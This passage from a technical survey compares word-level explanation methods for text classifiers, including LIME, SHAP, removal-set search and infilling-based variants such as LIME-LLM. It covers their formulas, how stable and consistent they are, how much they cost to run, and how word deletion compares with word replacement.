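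2. Ask the classifier for the probability of the class on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how much of the text is left: exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)). The setting ν, called the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from which words are present, so that close copies count more than distant ones.
5. Report the coefficients of this formula, or the largest of them, as the weights of the words.

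At the default bandwidth, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98. A copy that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. The fit in step 4 minimises

Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ βⱼ²

where πᵢ is the weight of copy i, yᵢ is the classifier's output on it, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if not. The last term discourages large coefficients, but with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words it makes almost no difference.

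As with Anchors, many of the copies are unnatural, such as "pitcher dropped in every". *LIME-LLM* (2026) avoids this by running the classifier on fluent variants of the text.

### What the coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. These values depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. They are easiest to interpret when the text is long and all copies count equally. In that case, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the classifier's average output on copies containing that word and the mean of the corresponding averages for the other words. A word therefore gets a large weight if the output tends to be higher when the word is present, whichever other words are missing.

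This is why LIME can handle words that can replace each other. For the model with "food", "about" and "everything", their formulas give about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two in a long text with equal weighting. When they ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a review of 35 distinct words, the results matched the theory for those settings. All three words had clearly larger coefficients than the remaining words, whose coefficients were near zero.

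Two of their results apply to the baseball classifier. If a model only checks whether one word is present, LIME's coefficient for that word converges to 1 and the other coefficients converge to 0. The explanation of a sum of models is also the sum of their explanations. The baseball score is a constant plus four one-word checks, each multiplied by its weight, so LIME recovers the four weights if it explains the score.

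For a linear model that uses tf-idf values, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately 1.36 × the model's coefficient × the word's tf-idf value. The factor exceeds 1 because this version of tf-idf scales each text's values to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their order. Mardaoui and Garreau derived this formula for a very large bandwidth, but it closely matched the results of running LIME with default settings on a text with 29 distinct words.

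These results are reassuring, but success on simple models doesn't guarantee sensible weights for a large neural network. The results also don't show how to choose the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to do so. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient, counting against the class, at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that in the version of LIME for tables of numbers, a poor choice of settings can also make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

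### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The words are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. For a text of L words, the Shapley value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S remain. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i when all the words are put in random order. The second is the change in output when word i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding word i, over all possible orders.

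In the baseball post, adding "pitcher" raises the score by 2.0 whichever words are already there. The second bracket is therefore always 2.0, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the Shapley value of "pitcher" is also 2.0. The same argument applies to the other words, so the Shapley value of each of the four words in the formula is its weight, and the other six words get 0. The values add up to 5.0, which is the score of the full post, 2.6, minus the score of an empty one, −2.4. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, call this property local accuracy.

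The three methods give different numbers when they explain the probability instead of the score:

| Word | Word omission | LIME, with unlimited copies | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher | 0.285 | 0.375 | 0.364 |
| inning | 0.181 | 0.262 | 0.251 |
| maine | 0.099 | 0.168 | 0.157 |
| ball | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| each other word | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |

The words are in the same order in all three columns, so each method would include "maine" in a set of three words. Only the Shapley values add up to the full difference of 0.848, apart from rounding. LIME's coefficients have no fixed total, and LIME gives a tiny weight to the six words that don't affect the classifier's output, because a straight line cannot fit the logistic curve exactly.

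For the model with "food", "about" and "everything", the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. "Food" gets most of the credit because it is enough on its own to produce the prediction, while "about" and "everything" produce it only together.

### How SHAP approximates them

Every additional word doubles the number of subsets. The baseball post has 1,024, but a text of 100 words has about 1.3 × 10^30, far too many to try. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to estimate Shapley values from a sample. Shapley value sampling draws random orders and adds the words one by one. KernelSHAP draws random subsets and fits a linear formula to the outputs, much as LIME does, but it weights the subsets differently and requires the word scores to add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty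 text. It gives the most weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. In a text of ten words, each subset of one or nine words has 70 times the weight of each subset of five.

For language models, the SHAP program also has PartitionExplainer, which groups words to reduce the number of queries. As *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) explains, the method works down a tree of groups, dividing the credit between the largest groups first and then within each group, until it reaches single words or a limit on the number of queries. If the tree is balanced, the work grows with the square of the number of words instead of doubling with each added word.

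The drawback of this saving is that the approximation considers only subsets in which the groups on other branches stay whole (*ShapBPT*, 2026). Suppose the first split of the baseball post separates "Our pitcher from Maine dropped" from "the ball in every inning". When the method works out the value of "pitcher", it keeps or removes the second half as a whole, so it never tests "pitcher" with "ball" but without "inning". This does no harm for the baseball score, because every word adds the same amount whichever other words are present.

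The grouping matters when words interact. If "about" and "everything" form one group and "food" is in another, the SHAP values become 1/2 for "food" and 1/4 for each of the other two. If "food" and "about" are together and "everything" is separate, the values become 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The classifier is the same in both cases, but in the second, "everything" gets a value of 0 even though the classifier uses it. A surprising zero from SHAP can therefore come from how the program grouped the text.

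### Rules for cutting the list

The simplest rule is to keep the k words with the highest weights. A fixed k can leave out words that narrowly miss the cut and include words that have no effect on the decision. In the baseball post, k = 5 gives the four words that matter and an arbitrary one of the six that don't. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found that earlier studies had used values of k from 1 to 11, where the 11 was a quarter of the average sentence length.

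A threshold keeps every word whose weight exceeds a set value, such as 0.1, so the number of words kept varies with the text. Kamp and colleagues point out that weights tend to shrink as sentences get longer, because credit for the prediction is divided among more words. A threshold that works for tweets may leave a long review without any explanation.

If people have marked reasons for the same task, k can be the average number of words they marked. Kamp and colleagues had models decide whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first. The pairs had 21 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and people marked about four. Choosing k this way makes the explanation look familiar, but doesn't show how many words the classifier needed. In the study of adult web pages, the smallest removal sets for the linear model had 15 words on average, so a list of four would usually have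 been too short to change the decision.

Kamp and colleagues proposed choosing k separately for each text by counting its peaks. A word is a peak if its weight is higher than those of both neighbours and above the average for the text. In the baseball post, "pitcher" and "maine" are peaks, but "ball" is not, because its weight is exactly the average of 0.5. "Inning" is the last word and has only one neighbour, so a program needs an extra rule for it. On the sentence pairs, SHAP's weights had an average of 4.5 peaks, close to the four words that people marked. The method is a reasonable fallback when nobody has marked any words, but it tends to pick one word out of a phrase, which is less suitable for a reader than for a list.

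All of these rules have to handle negative weights. Suppose the baseball classifier also subtracted 1.2 for "dropped". The top three words by absolute weight would then be "pitcher", "inning" and "dropped", and a reader would think "dropped" was a reason to call the post baseball when it is a reason not to. A set given as the reason for a decision should contain only words with positive weights. Words that count against the class can go in a second set with its own label. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that earlier methods for choosing k automatically did not explicitly account for negative weights.

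The units a method weights may also not be whole words. Language models split rare words into pieces, so a method can return one weight for "pitch" and another for "er". Adding the weights of the pieces gives one number per word and doesn't change the total of the Shapley values. If a method weights each occurrence of a repeated word separately, those weights need to be added too. For example, if a classifier checks only whether a review contains "excellent" and the word appears five times, each occurrence has a Shapley value of one fifth. All five may fall below a threshold that their sum would pass. LIME avoids this by deleting all occurrences of a word together.

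A correct list of words can still be unreadable when plotted. Zia and Malik tested the standard plots of LIME and SHAP weights in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, which are written from right to left. A text-recognition program got between 82% and 98% of the characters in the labels wrong because the plotting software had reversed the words or broken up joined letters, though this did not affect the weights.

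### Removing words in order until the class changes

LIME-C and SHAP-C delete words in order of weight, starting with the highest, and stop as soon as the classifier's predicted class changes. The deleted words are the explanation. For the baseball post, both methods return {pitcher, inning}.

The resulting set may not be minimal. In the three-feature system from the first section, A3 has the highest Shapley value, so SHAP-C would return all three features, as SEDC does. Checking the finished set for unnecessary words takes only one more query per word.

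Ramon and colleagues compared both methods with SEDC on 13 data sets, with a limit of 30 features per explanation and 5,000 altered copies for LIME and SHAP. On linear models, all three explained at least 97% of decisions on average, and their sets had the same median size. On nonlinear models, LIME-C explained 91.8% on average, SHAP-C 89.3% and SEDC 88.5%. Their version of SEDC stopped after 50 rounds, which was too few for some models where no single deletion had an effect. They concluded that LIME-C was best overall because its results and running times varied least.

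The case is weaker for text. Only three of the data sets were text: two collections of tweets and one of posts from internet discussion groups. On these, every method explained about 99% of decisions or more, and the median set had one or two words. SEDC was also much faster. On the discussion posts with a nonlinear model, its median time was 0.09 seconds, against 2.16 for LIME-C and 2.53 for SHAP-C. SEDC's failures came from records of behaviour, such as Facebook likes, where it explained 70% of decisions and LIME-C explained 93%. The text classifiers were support vector machines and the texts had at most 68 distinct words on average, so these results don't show which method is best for long documents and large language models.

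On fraud data, where almost no cases belonged to the class of interest, SHAP-C returned all zeros for cases with more than 12 features and explained only 75% of the nonlinear model's decisions. Increasing the number of altered copies from 5,000 to 7,000 raised that share to as much as 100%, so a list of zeros from a sampling method may only mean that the sample was too small.

### Different runs, different words

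Methods that draw random samples can return different words each time they run. Yang and colleagues measured this on 500 restaurant and other business reviews from Yelp, which BERT, a language model from 2018, had classified as positive or negative. They ran KernelSHAP five times on each review and counted how many of the top five words two runs had in common:

| Altered copies per run | Shared words in the top five | Seconds per explanation |
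|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.45 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 3.73 | 123 |

With 200 copies, a number common in earlier studies, two explanations of the same decision typically shared one word out of five. Even with 8,000 copies, more than one word in five depended on chance. Explanations of longer texts were less consistent, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the class, and that a small sample may miss the combinations that matter.

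LIME is also unstable. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, kept the texts and classifiers the same and varied only the number of altered copies, from 1,000 to 7,000. The average similarity to the explanations from the default 5,000 copies was 82% and 84% on two collections of texts and 71.5% on longer film reviews from IMDb, where the differences were especially large below 4,000 copies. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) also found LIME less stable on longer sequences of logged events. For a neural network, the correlation between sequence length and stability was −0.66.

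*Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022), in contrast, calls LIME relatively stable. It simulated the equations that LIME solves and found that small errors in the inputs do not grow into large errors in the coefficients. The two findings are compatible, because a numerically sound calculation can still give different answers when it starts from different random samples.

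*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, so that a run can be repeated. This helps with record-keeping, but it hides the variation between runs without removing it. A better check is to run the method several times with different seeds and keep the words that recur. If few do, the sample is too small. *S-LIME* (2021) points out that it is hard to know how many copies are enough without such repeated runs. PartitionExplainer avoids this source of variation because it works through a fixed tree instead of drawing at random, but its results still depend on the tree.

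### Different methods, different words

Two methods can also disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared the top 11 words from LIME, KernelSHAP and several methods that use a model's internals. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same position in both lists. This measure is stricter than necessary for choosing a set, because it counts two words that swap places as two disagreements. Over the whole ranking, LIME's correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

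Some of KernelSHAP's disagreement with other methods may be sampling noise, since repeated runs at common sample sizes give different results. Kamp and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used PartitionExplainer instead of KernelSHAP, and it and LIME agreed more than any other pair of the six methods they tested, particularly for small k. However, they tested only one model and one task.

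The choice of k also affects these comparisons. As k approaches the length of the text, any two lists will contain nearly all the same words, so agreement rises even if the methods are no more alike. A report that two methods agree therefore means little unless it also gives k and the length of the texts.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure slightly different things. The sets that SEDC and Anchors return also differ slightly in meaning. A word that appears in both the LIME and SHAP lists probably matters to the classifier. If it appears in only one, deleting it, alone and together with other words, is a direct way to test whether it matters.

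### Costs, and explaining without new queries

By default, LIME queries the classifier about 5,000 times for each explanation and SHAP about 500 times. Explaining a thousand decisions takes five million queries with LIME or half a million with SHAP. At the speeds Delaunay measured, 5,000 queries would take between 13 and 31 seconds on the fast decision models, and between 40 minutes and almost seven hours on a model that writes out its answer or reasoning. Using more copies to stabilise the results multiplies the number of queries and the time they take.

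Training a second model to predict the weights can save time. Yang and colleagues did this with Shapley values and cut the time per explanation from 3.47 seconds to less than 0.05. The second model predicts the same weights for a text every time, but it must be trained on reliable Shapley values for thousands of texts. Their most stable method took 184 seconds per review on Yelp, so 5,000 training texts would take about 255 hours.

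Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, do without additional queries altogether. Their method, published in August 2026, needs only a collection of texts and the decisions that the classifier has already made on them. It fits one formula to the whole collection:

prediction ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ)

Here G is the best guess before seeing any words, fⱼ is what word j adds to it, and F is the logistic function. During training, the method repeatedly hides a random selection of words and fits the formula to give the best possible guess from the rest. For text, an existing language model turns each token into an embedding, and one linear function, shared by all tokens, turns each embedding into a weight. After training, explaining another text takes almost no time. The method also works if the classifier returns only labels.

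Rawal and colleagues tested it on a language model that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts. Law students had marked the passages that they considered responsible for each judgment. The test measured how well each method's weights separated marked from unmarked passages, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing should achieve:

| Method | Agreement with the students' marks |
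|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's internals | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random weights | 0.47 |

Rule of Thumb's lead over SHAP is small. On a second measure, which focuses on how many of the highly weighted passages the students had marked, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77 and SHAP scored 0.76. The test also covered only 101 cases, all of which the model had predicted correctly. Rawal and colleagues excluded wrong predictions because the students had explained the actual judgments. That is sensible for this comparison, but the scores measure only plausibility, not faithfulness, and don't cover the decisions a developer would most want to understand.

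The difference in speed is much larger. On a laptop, preparing the formula and producing the first explanation took 1,160 seconds, and each further explanation took less than 0.1 milliseconds. SHAP took 1,320 seconds for every case. Rawal and colleagues also explained GPT-4.1-nano's classifications of 1,600 film reviews, a task for which they considered LIME and SHAP infeasible. Their explanations reached an agreement of 0.72 with human marks.

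Rule of Thumb achieves this by measuring how much knowing that a word is present helps someone predict the output, whereas LIME and SHAP measure how the output changes when the word is missing. The two kinds of measure can differ even in direction. For one patient in a test on diabetes data, age lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb but raised it according to SHAP.

The new definition has an advantage when a classifier behaves oddly on altered inputs. Rawal and colleagues tested models built to detect such inputs and hide their reliance on race or gender. In ten experiments on tabular data, Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first in at least 89% of cases, while LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5%, with one exception.

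However, a word can predict the decision without having any effect on it. Suppose the baseball classifier does not use the word "umpire", but the word appears mostly in posts that also contain "pitcher" and "inning". It then helps to predict the label "baseball", so Rule of Thumb would give it a positive weight. Rawal and colleagues treat this as an advantage. In a test of CV screening, they added race, gender and political orientation to the explanation, although the classifier had received none of these as input. This helps to find out whether decisions follow a pattern, but it cannot show that the classifier used a particular word.

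The method also loses some of the detail of a local explanation. It adds up one contribution per token, so it captures a combination such as "not bad" only to the extent that the embeddings already do. And because one formula covers the whole collection, it may miss a quirk that affects only a few texts. Someone who can query the classifier at all can use Rule of Thumb to choose candidate words with little computation, then delete them to see whether the decision changes. For "umpire", a single query would show that deleting the word leaves the score the same.

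## Replacing words instead of deleting them

LIME, SHAP and the searches for removal sets all run a classifier on texts with words missing, such as "pitcher dropped in every". These texts are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. This isn't a problem for the baseball classifier, but a neural network's output on them may reveal little about its original decision. Replacing words instead of deleting them can make the texts more natural, but the new words can themselves affect the classifier's output.

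### Why broken text can mislead

In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of every normal sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer for any text without a verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" reverses its output, so a method that deletes words would give "was" a large weight. But normal sentences all have verbs, so the classifier never reverses its answer on them.

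In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that such a weight records a real effect of removing a word on this particular model's output. A removal set is also true as stated, however odd the altered text looks. But they object that people expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned about the words. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its decisions by replacing each word with a mask token, a special symbol for a gap. The mask token is then the whole input, so every explanation depends on the model's output for that token. The sentiment training never included it, so that output depends largely on the model's settings and random starting values.

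The errors can also lean towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often each class occurs among complete and altered inputs:

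bias = Σ q(c) ln(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the classifier puts in class c, and q(c) is the share of altered inputs that it puts in that class. A value of 0 means the shares are the same.

This measure also counts the effect of losing real evidence as bias. Suppose half of all posts are like the one about the pitcher and the other half contain none of the four baseball words. If we delete each word with probability one half, the classifier labels 28% of posts "baseball" instead of 50%, which gives a bias of 0.10. The classifier ignores grammar, so broken grammar can't be the cause.

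Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a linear formula that adjusts the classifier's scores on altered inputs. They fit it so that the adjusted scores predict the class of the complete input. This takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals, but the fitting favors formulas that restore the original class even when the missing words were the reason for that class.

### Deletion and mask tokens

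Deletion adds no new words and works with any classifier, but it changes the grammar and moves the remaining words closer together. Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the other words in position and marks where the word was.

Hase and colleagues compared several rules for removing tokens. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens under each rule and measured how far accuracy fell. They used BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, with ten training runs for each. One of the two best rules was to replace the tokens with a mask token. The other was to make the network ignore the missing positions, which requires access to its internals. When RoBERTa classified sentences from film reviews, accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with the best rule. A mask token makes most sense for a model that was trained with it, as BERT was. A classifier behind a web service may treat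 the same symbol as an unfamiliar word.

Training the classifier on incomplete texts removes much of the problem. It made accuracy on altered texts up to 22.9 points more robust and nearly erased the differences between the rules, but lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points on average. Developers can do this while they are still building the classifier, but it doesn't solve the problem for one already in use, because retraining produces a different classifier from the one that made the decision.

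### Letting a masked language model fill the gap

A masked language model such as BERT predicts a missing word from the words around it. Input marginalisation, a method from 2020, uses these predictions to weight a word:

weight = f(text) − Σ p(v) · f(text with v in the gap)

The sum runs over the candidate words v, and p(v) is the probability BERT assigns to v. The published version compares log-odds instead of probabilities, but the idea is the same. The altered texts are fluent, and averaging over many candidates reduces the influence of any single one.

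The weakness is that the best candidate is often the deleted word itself. The table shows the effect on the baseball score, using invented probabilities and assuming that no other candidate changes the score.

| Word | Weight by deletion | Chance that the model restores it | Weight by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| inning | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| maine | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
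| ball | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The classifier hasn't changed, but "Maine" now comes first because many other places would fit in the sentence. The weights reflect both how much the classifier relies on a word and how hard the word is to guess.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a related objection from the theory of causality. Removing a word is an intervention, so it should break the link between that word and the rest of the text. A replacement chosen to fit the remaining words keeps this link, while one drawn independently of them breaks it but again produces unnatural text.

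In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that BERT's first choice of replacement was the original word 49%, 59% and 65% of the time on three real data sets, with an average probability above 0.8 in those cases. In "hot air balloons", each word is almost certain given the other two, so all three get weights near zero. The weights stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers. Excluding the original word may make the text unnatural again, because the remaining candidates can be very improbable.

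They also found that the earlier evidence for input marginalisation came from a test biased in its favour, because both the test and the method replaced words with BERT's suggestions. The test replaced words in order of weight and tracked how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Input marginalisation beat plain deletion on this test, but deletion won when the test deleted the words instead.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers removed the highest-weighted words from every training and test text and retrained the classifier. Lower accuracy after retraining means the method found words that were more useful for classification. With 10% of the words deleted from film-review sentences, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for word omission and 76.2% for input marginalisation. Deleting random words lowered it to 89.2%. The other comparisons between word omission and input marginalisation showed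 no statistically significant difference. On all three data sets, word omission also agreed better overall with the words people had marked.

One reason is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so fluent replacement had little to repair. LIME's altered texts, which lack about half their words on average, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Some of that loss comes from missing evidence, but replacement has more room to help. When Pham and colleagues had BERT fill LIME's gaps, the new weights did better in the retraining tests. With 30% of the words deleted, accuracy fell to 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME. Agreement with human marks, which measures plausibility, became slightly worse.

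### Removing whole sentences

Rychener and colleagues avoid most broken grammar by removing whole sentences. They altered 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and measured how far BERT's representations moved from those of the originals. The distance was 8.6 after removing random words and 4.1 after removing a sentence with the same number of words. For every language model they tried except RoBERTa, a second program could barely tell passages with a missing sentence from complete ones.

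Using sentences instead of words also leaves far fewer combinations to try. The passages averaged 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences, which gives about 2.8 × 10^41 combinations of words but only 34 of sentences. Twenty queries can cover more than half of the sentence combinations.

To test the method, they trained a classifier to decide whether a passage answered a question, so the sentence with the answer should matter most. With 10 altered copies per passage, their method scored 88.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct sentence. LIME scored 37.7 with 10 copies and 58.0 with 100. The task favours sentence removal, since LIME's word weights had to be added up by sentence. LIME also normally uses 5,000 copies, far more than the 100 used here.

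Removing whole sentences gives a coarser explanation. A removed sentence may contain "worst", "villain" and ten other words, and the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The method is useless for the baseball post, which has only one sentence. In a long document, a user can first find the important sentences and then test words within them, but as Rychener and colleagues note, the second step produces broken text again.

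### Building neighbours from other texts

Deleting words from a short text produces few distinct copies. "The desserts were very bland" has only 32 combinations of present and missing words, counting the full and the empty text. Cai (2021), in *XPROAX*, proposed generating new texts in the neighbourhood of the original instead. An autoencoder, a network that turns a text into a row of numbers and back, makes this possible:

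1. Find real texts that the classifier puts in the opposite class and whose numbers are close to those of the original.
2. Mix the numbers of pairs of these texts to get new starting points.
3. Move in small steps from the new points towards the original and turn each step back into a text.
4. Query the classifier on these texts and fit a linear formula to its outputs.

The steps cross the boundary between the classes, so they show which changes reverse the decision. They can also add informative words that the original text lacks. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) explained why a network classified the review about the bland desserts as negative. The neighbours showed that "sausage" and "rooms" also influenced the network in similar reviews. The network classified one generated text as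 negative even though it praised the sausage. This is useful to a developer, but a word-set explanation of the original review can't include "sausage", because the review doesn't contain that word.

The explanation now depends on a second network that is as hard to understand as the first. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) tested this dependence in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* by replacing XPROAX's autoencoder with a different type that had the same structure. For "stay the hell away from this book", the new autoencoder produced neighbours such as "where s the new wave". In a test that changed influential words in Amazon reviews, the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 0.332 with the new autoencoder, compared with 0.567 with the original.

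The proposed alternative, XPROB, edits real texts from the opposite class by inserting words from the original. It puts each word where it best fits its neighbours, based on how often such combinations occur in a collection of 20,000 texts. For the baseball post, it might start with "Our dog dropped the ball in the lake", which scores −1.9. Replacing "dog" with "pitcher" raises the score to 0.1 and changes the class to "baseball".

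XPROB's edits are easy to inspect, and XPROB took about 1 second per explanation of a BERT classifier, compared with 9 for XPROAX. Its weights for the same adjective in similar sentences also varied less than those of LIME or XPROAX. But it uses only adjacent words as context, so it can still produce texts like "a ridiculous sta to french students". It also measures a word's effect largely in sentences other than the one being explained, where the effect may differ if the word interacts with its context.

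XPROB and XPROAX caused much larger drops in confidence than LIME in this test, 0.58 against 0.35 for BERT on Amazon reviews. However, the test masked words that supported the decision and also inserted words that opposed it. LIME's explanations contain only words from the text, so the test had fewer words to insert for LIME.

### Free paraphrase and controlled infilling

Large language models can write fluent neighbours without a specially trained autoencoder. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) use the classifier's responses to guide the language model, so that the neighbours include texts from every class. Their method also suggests the edits most likely to influence the decision.

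A paraphrase usually changes several words at once, so their effects are hard to separate. "Our pitcher from Maine let us down all game" lacks both "inning" and "ball", and it scores 2.0 lower for baseball than the original sentence. If every paraphrase keeps or drops these two words together, a linear fit can determine only their total effect of 2.0, and it could assign 1.0 to each word even if their actual effects differ.

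*LIME-LLM*, from January 2026, addresses this by controlling which words change. For each new text, a list specifies the words to keep, and a language model must copy them exactly and fill the other positions. Half of the texts are neutral, meant to keep the original class, and half are boundary texts, meant to change it. For boundary texts, the instructions forbid replacing important words with synonyms, such as "terrible" with "poor". The classifier then scores all the texts, and the method fits a linear formula as LIME does.

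If "pitcher" and "inning" are hidden, a boundary text might be "Our goalkeeper from Maine dropped the ball in every match". This text is fluent, and using a fixed list of hidden words makes it possible to separate their effects across several texts. However, *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (2021) observes that removal takes a concept away, while substitution brings in a new one that can change the prediction by itself. LIME-LLM's formula records only whether the original word is present, so it treats a neutral replacement and an opposite one as the same change.

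The choice of hidden words can also bias the result. For boundary texts, LIME-LLM tends to hide words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. It may rarely hide a word like "maine", which seems irrelevant but influences the classifier. LIME-LLM also uses only 20 texts per explanation, and these cannot by themselves determine a separate weight for each word in a text of 30 or 40 words.

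### LIME-LLM's results and the scores below 0.5

The evaluation covered 150 texts, 50 from each of three collections, all of which a BERT classifier had classified correctly. SST-2 contains film-review sentences, CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not, and HateXplain contains social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The CoLA texts were all unacceptable, and the HateXplain texts were all hateful or offensive. The score is ROC-AUC, the chance that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one:

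| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's internals | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.579 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.521 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.255 | 0.336 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.391 | 0.480 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on each collection, but some of the other scores are suspicious. *LIME-LLM* attributes LIME's 0.255 on CoLA to broken texts that provide no signal, but a method without any signal should score about 0.5. LIME's score means that it systematically ranked the marked words near the bottom. Reversing LIME's order would give 0.745, and reversing LLiMe's would give 0.609, both higher than LIME-LLM's 0.598.

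A sign error could produce this pattern. If the weights always referred to the same class, such as "acceptable", the words responsible for "unacceptable" would get negative weights and be ranked last. On SST-2, where the texts were balanced between positive and negative, the order would be right for half of the texts and reversed for the other half, so the average score would be near 0.5, and LIME scored 0.510. This is only a possible explanation, but *LIME-LLM* doesn't specify which class the weights refer to or how the evaluation treats negative weights. Pham and colleagues set negative weights to zero before comparing them with human marks. The reported improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME are weak evidence for fluent replacement until someone repeats the comparison with the signs checked.

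According to the main text, two people marked the test sets independently, but according to an appendix, people verified marks that a language model had produced for SST-2 and CoLA. That model was an earlier Claude, and a later Claude wrote LIME-LLM's texts, so the two may treat the same words as important. This can't fully explain LIME-LLM's score on SST-2, which was just as high when Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the texts, though it fell to 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

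LIME-LLM's advantage in efficiency is clearer. It explained all 150 texts in 58 minutes with 150 calls to the language model, while LLiMe took 11 hours and 3,550 calls. LIME-LLM also queries the classifier only 20 times per explanation, which saves time if the classifier is slow. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

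### Choosing a rule and testing whether it matters

Deletion shows what the classifier would have done if the writer had left a word out, and replacement shows what it would have done with a different word, so the choice depends on the question. Deletion is easy to reproduce and usually good enough for a classifier that ignores word order, or for testing one or two words at a time. When half the words are removed, a mask token or controlled infilling is worth trying. Infilling is especially useful for explaining grammar judgments, because deleting words can create new errors instead of showing which word caused the original one. For long documents, removing whole sentences is a good first step.

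Whatever the rule, a few extra queries can show whether the explanation depends on it:

1. Choose the words to remove from each copy, then make two versions of the copy, one by deletion and one by infilling.
2. Compute weights from each group with the same settings, and compare the top-k sets.
3. Repeat one of the rules with a different random choice of words, to see how much the sets differ by chance.

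If the two rules disagree much more than two runs of the same rule, the choice of rule matters. In the baseball example, the top two words are {pitcher, inning} by deletion and {maine, inning} by replacement. They differ because infilling puts "pitcher" back into most of the gaps where it was removed. Anyone who uses infilling should therefore count how often the original word or a close synonym returns. For deletion and mask tokens, a useful check is to remove words that seem irrelevant and see whether the outputs drift towards one class.

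*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) checks an explanation by masking the words it weights most heavily and having a second language model fill the gaps so as to change the class. The fewer words that must be replaced to change the class, the better the weights. The result also depends on the second model's skill, so this check works better for comparing several explanations of the same text than for judging one alone.

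If the sets still differ, a display can state the rule along with the words, as in "Deleting 'pitcher' and 'inning' changes the class." This is true of the baseball post even though a language model filling the same gaps may put both words back.

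## Testing whether the words matter to the classifier

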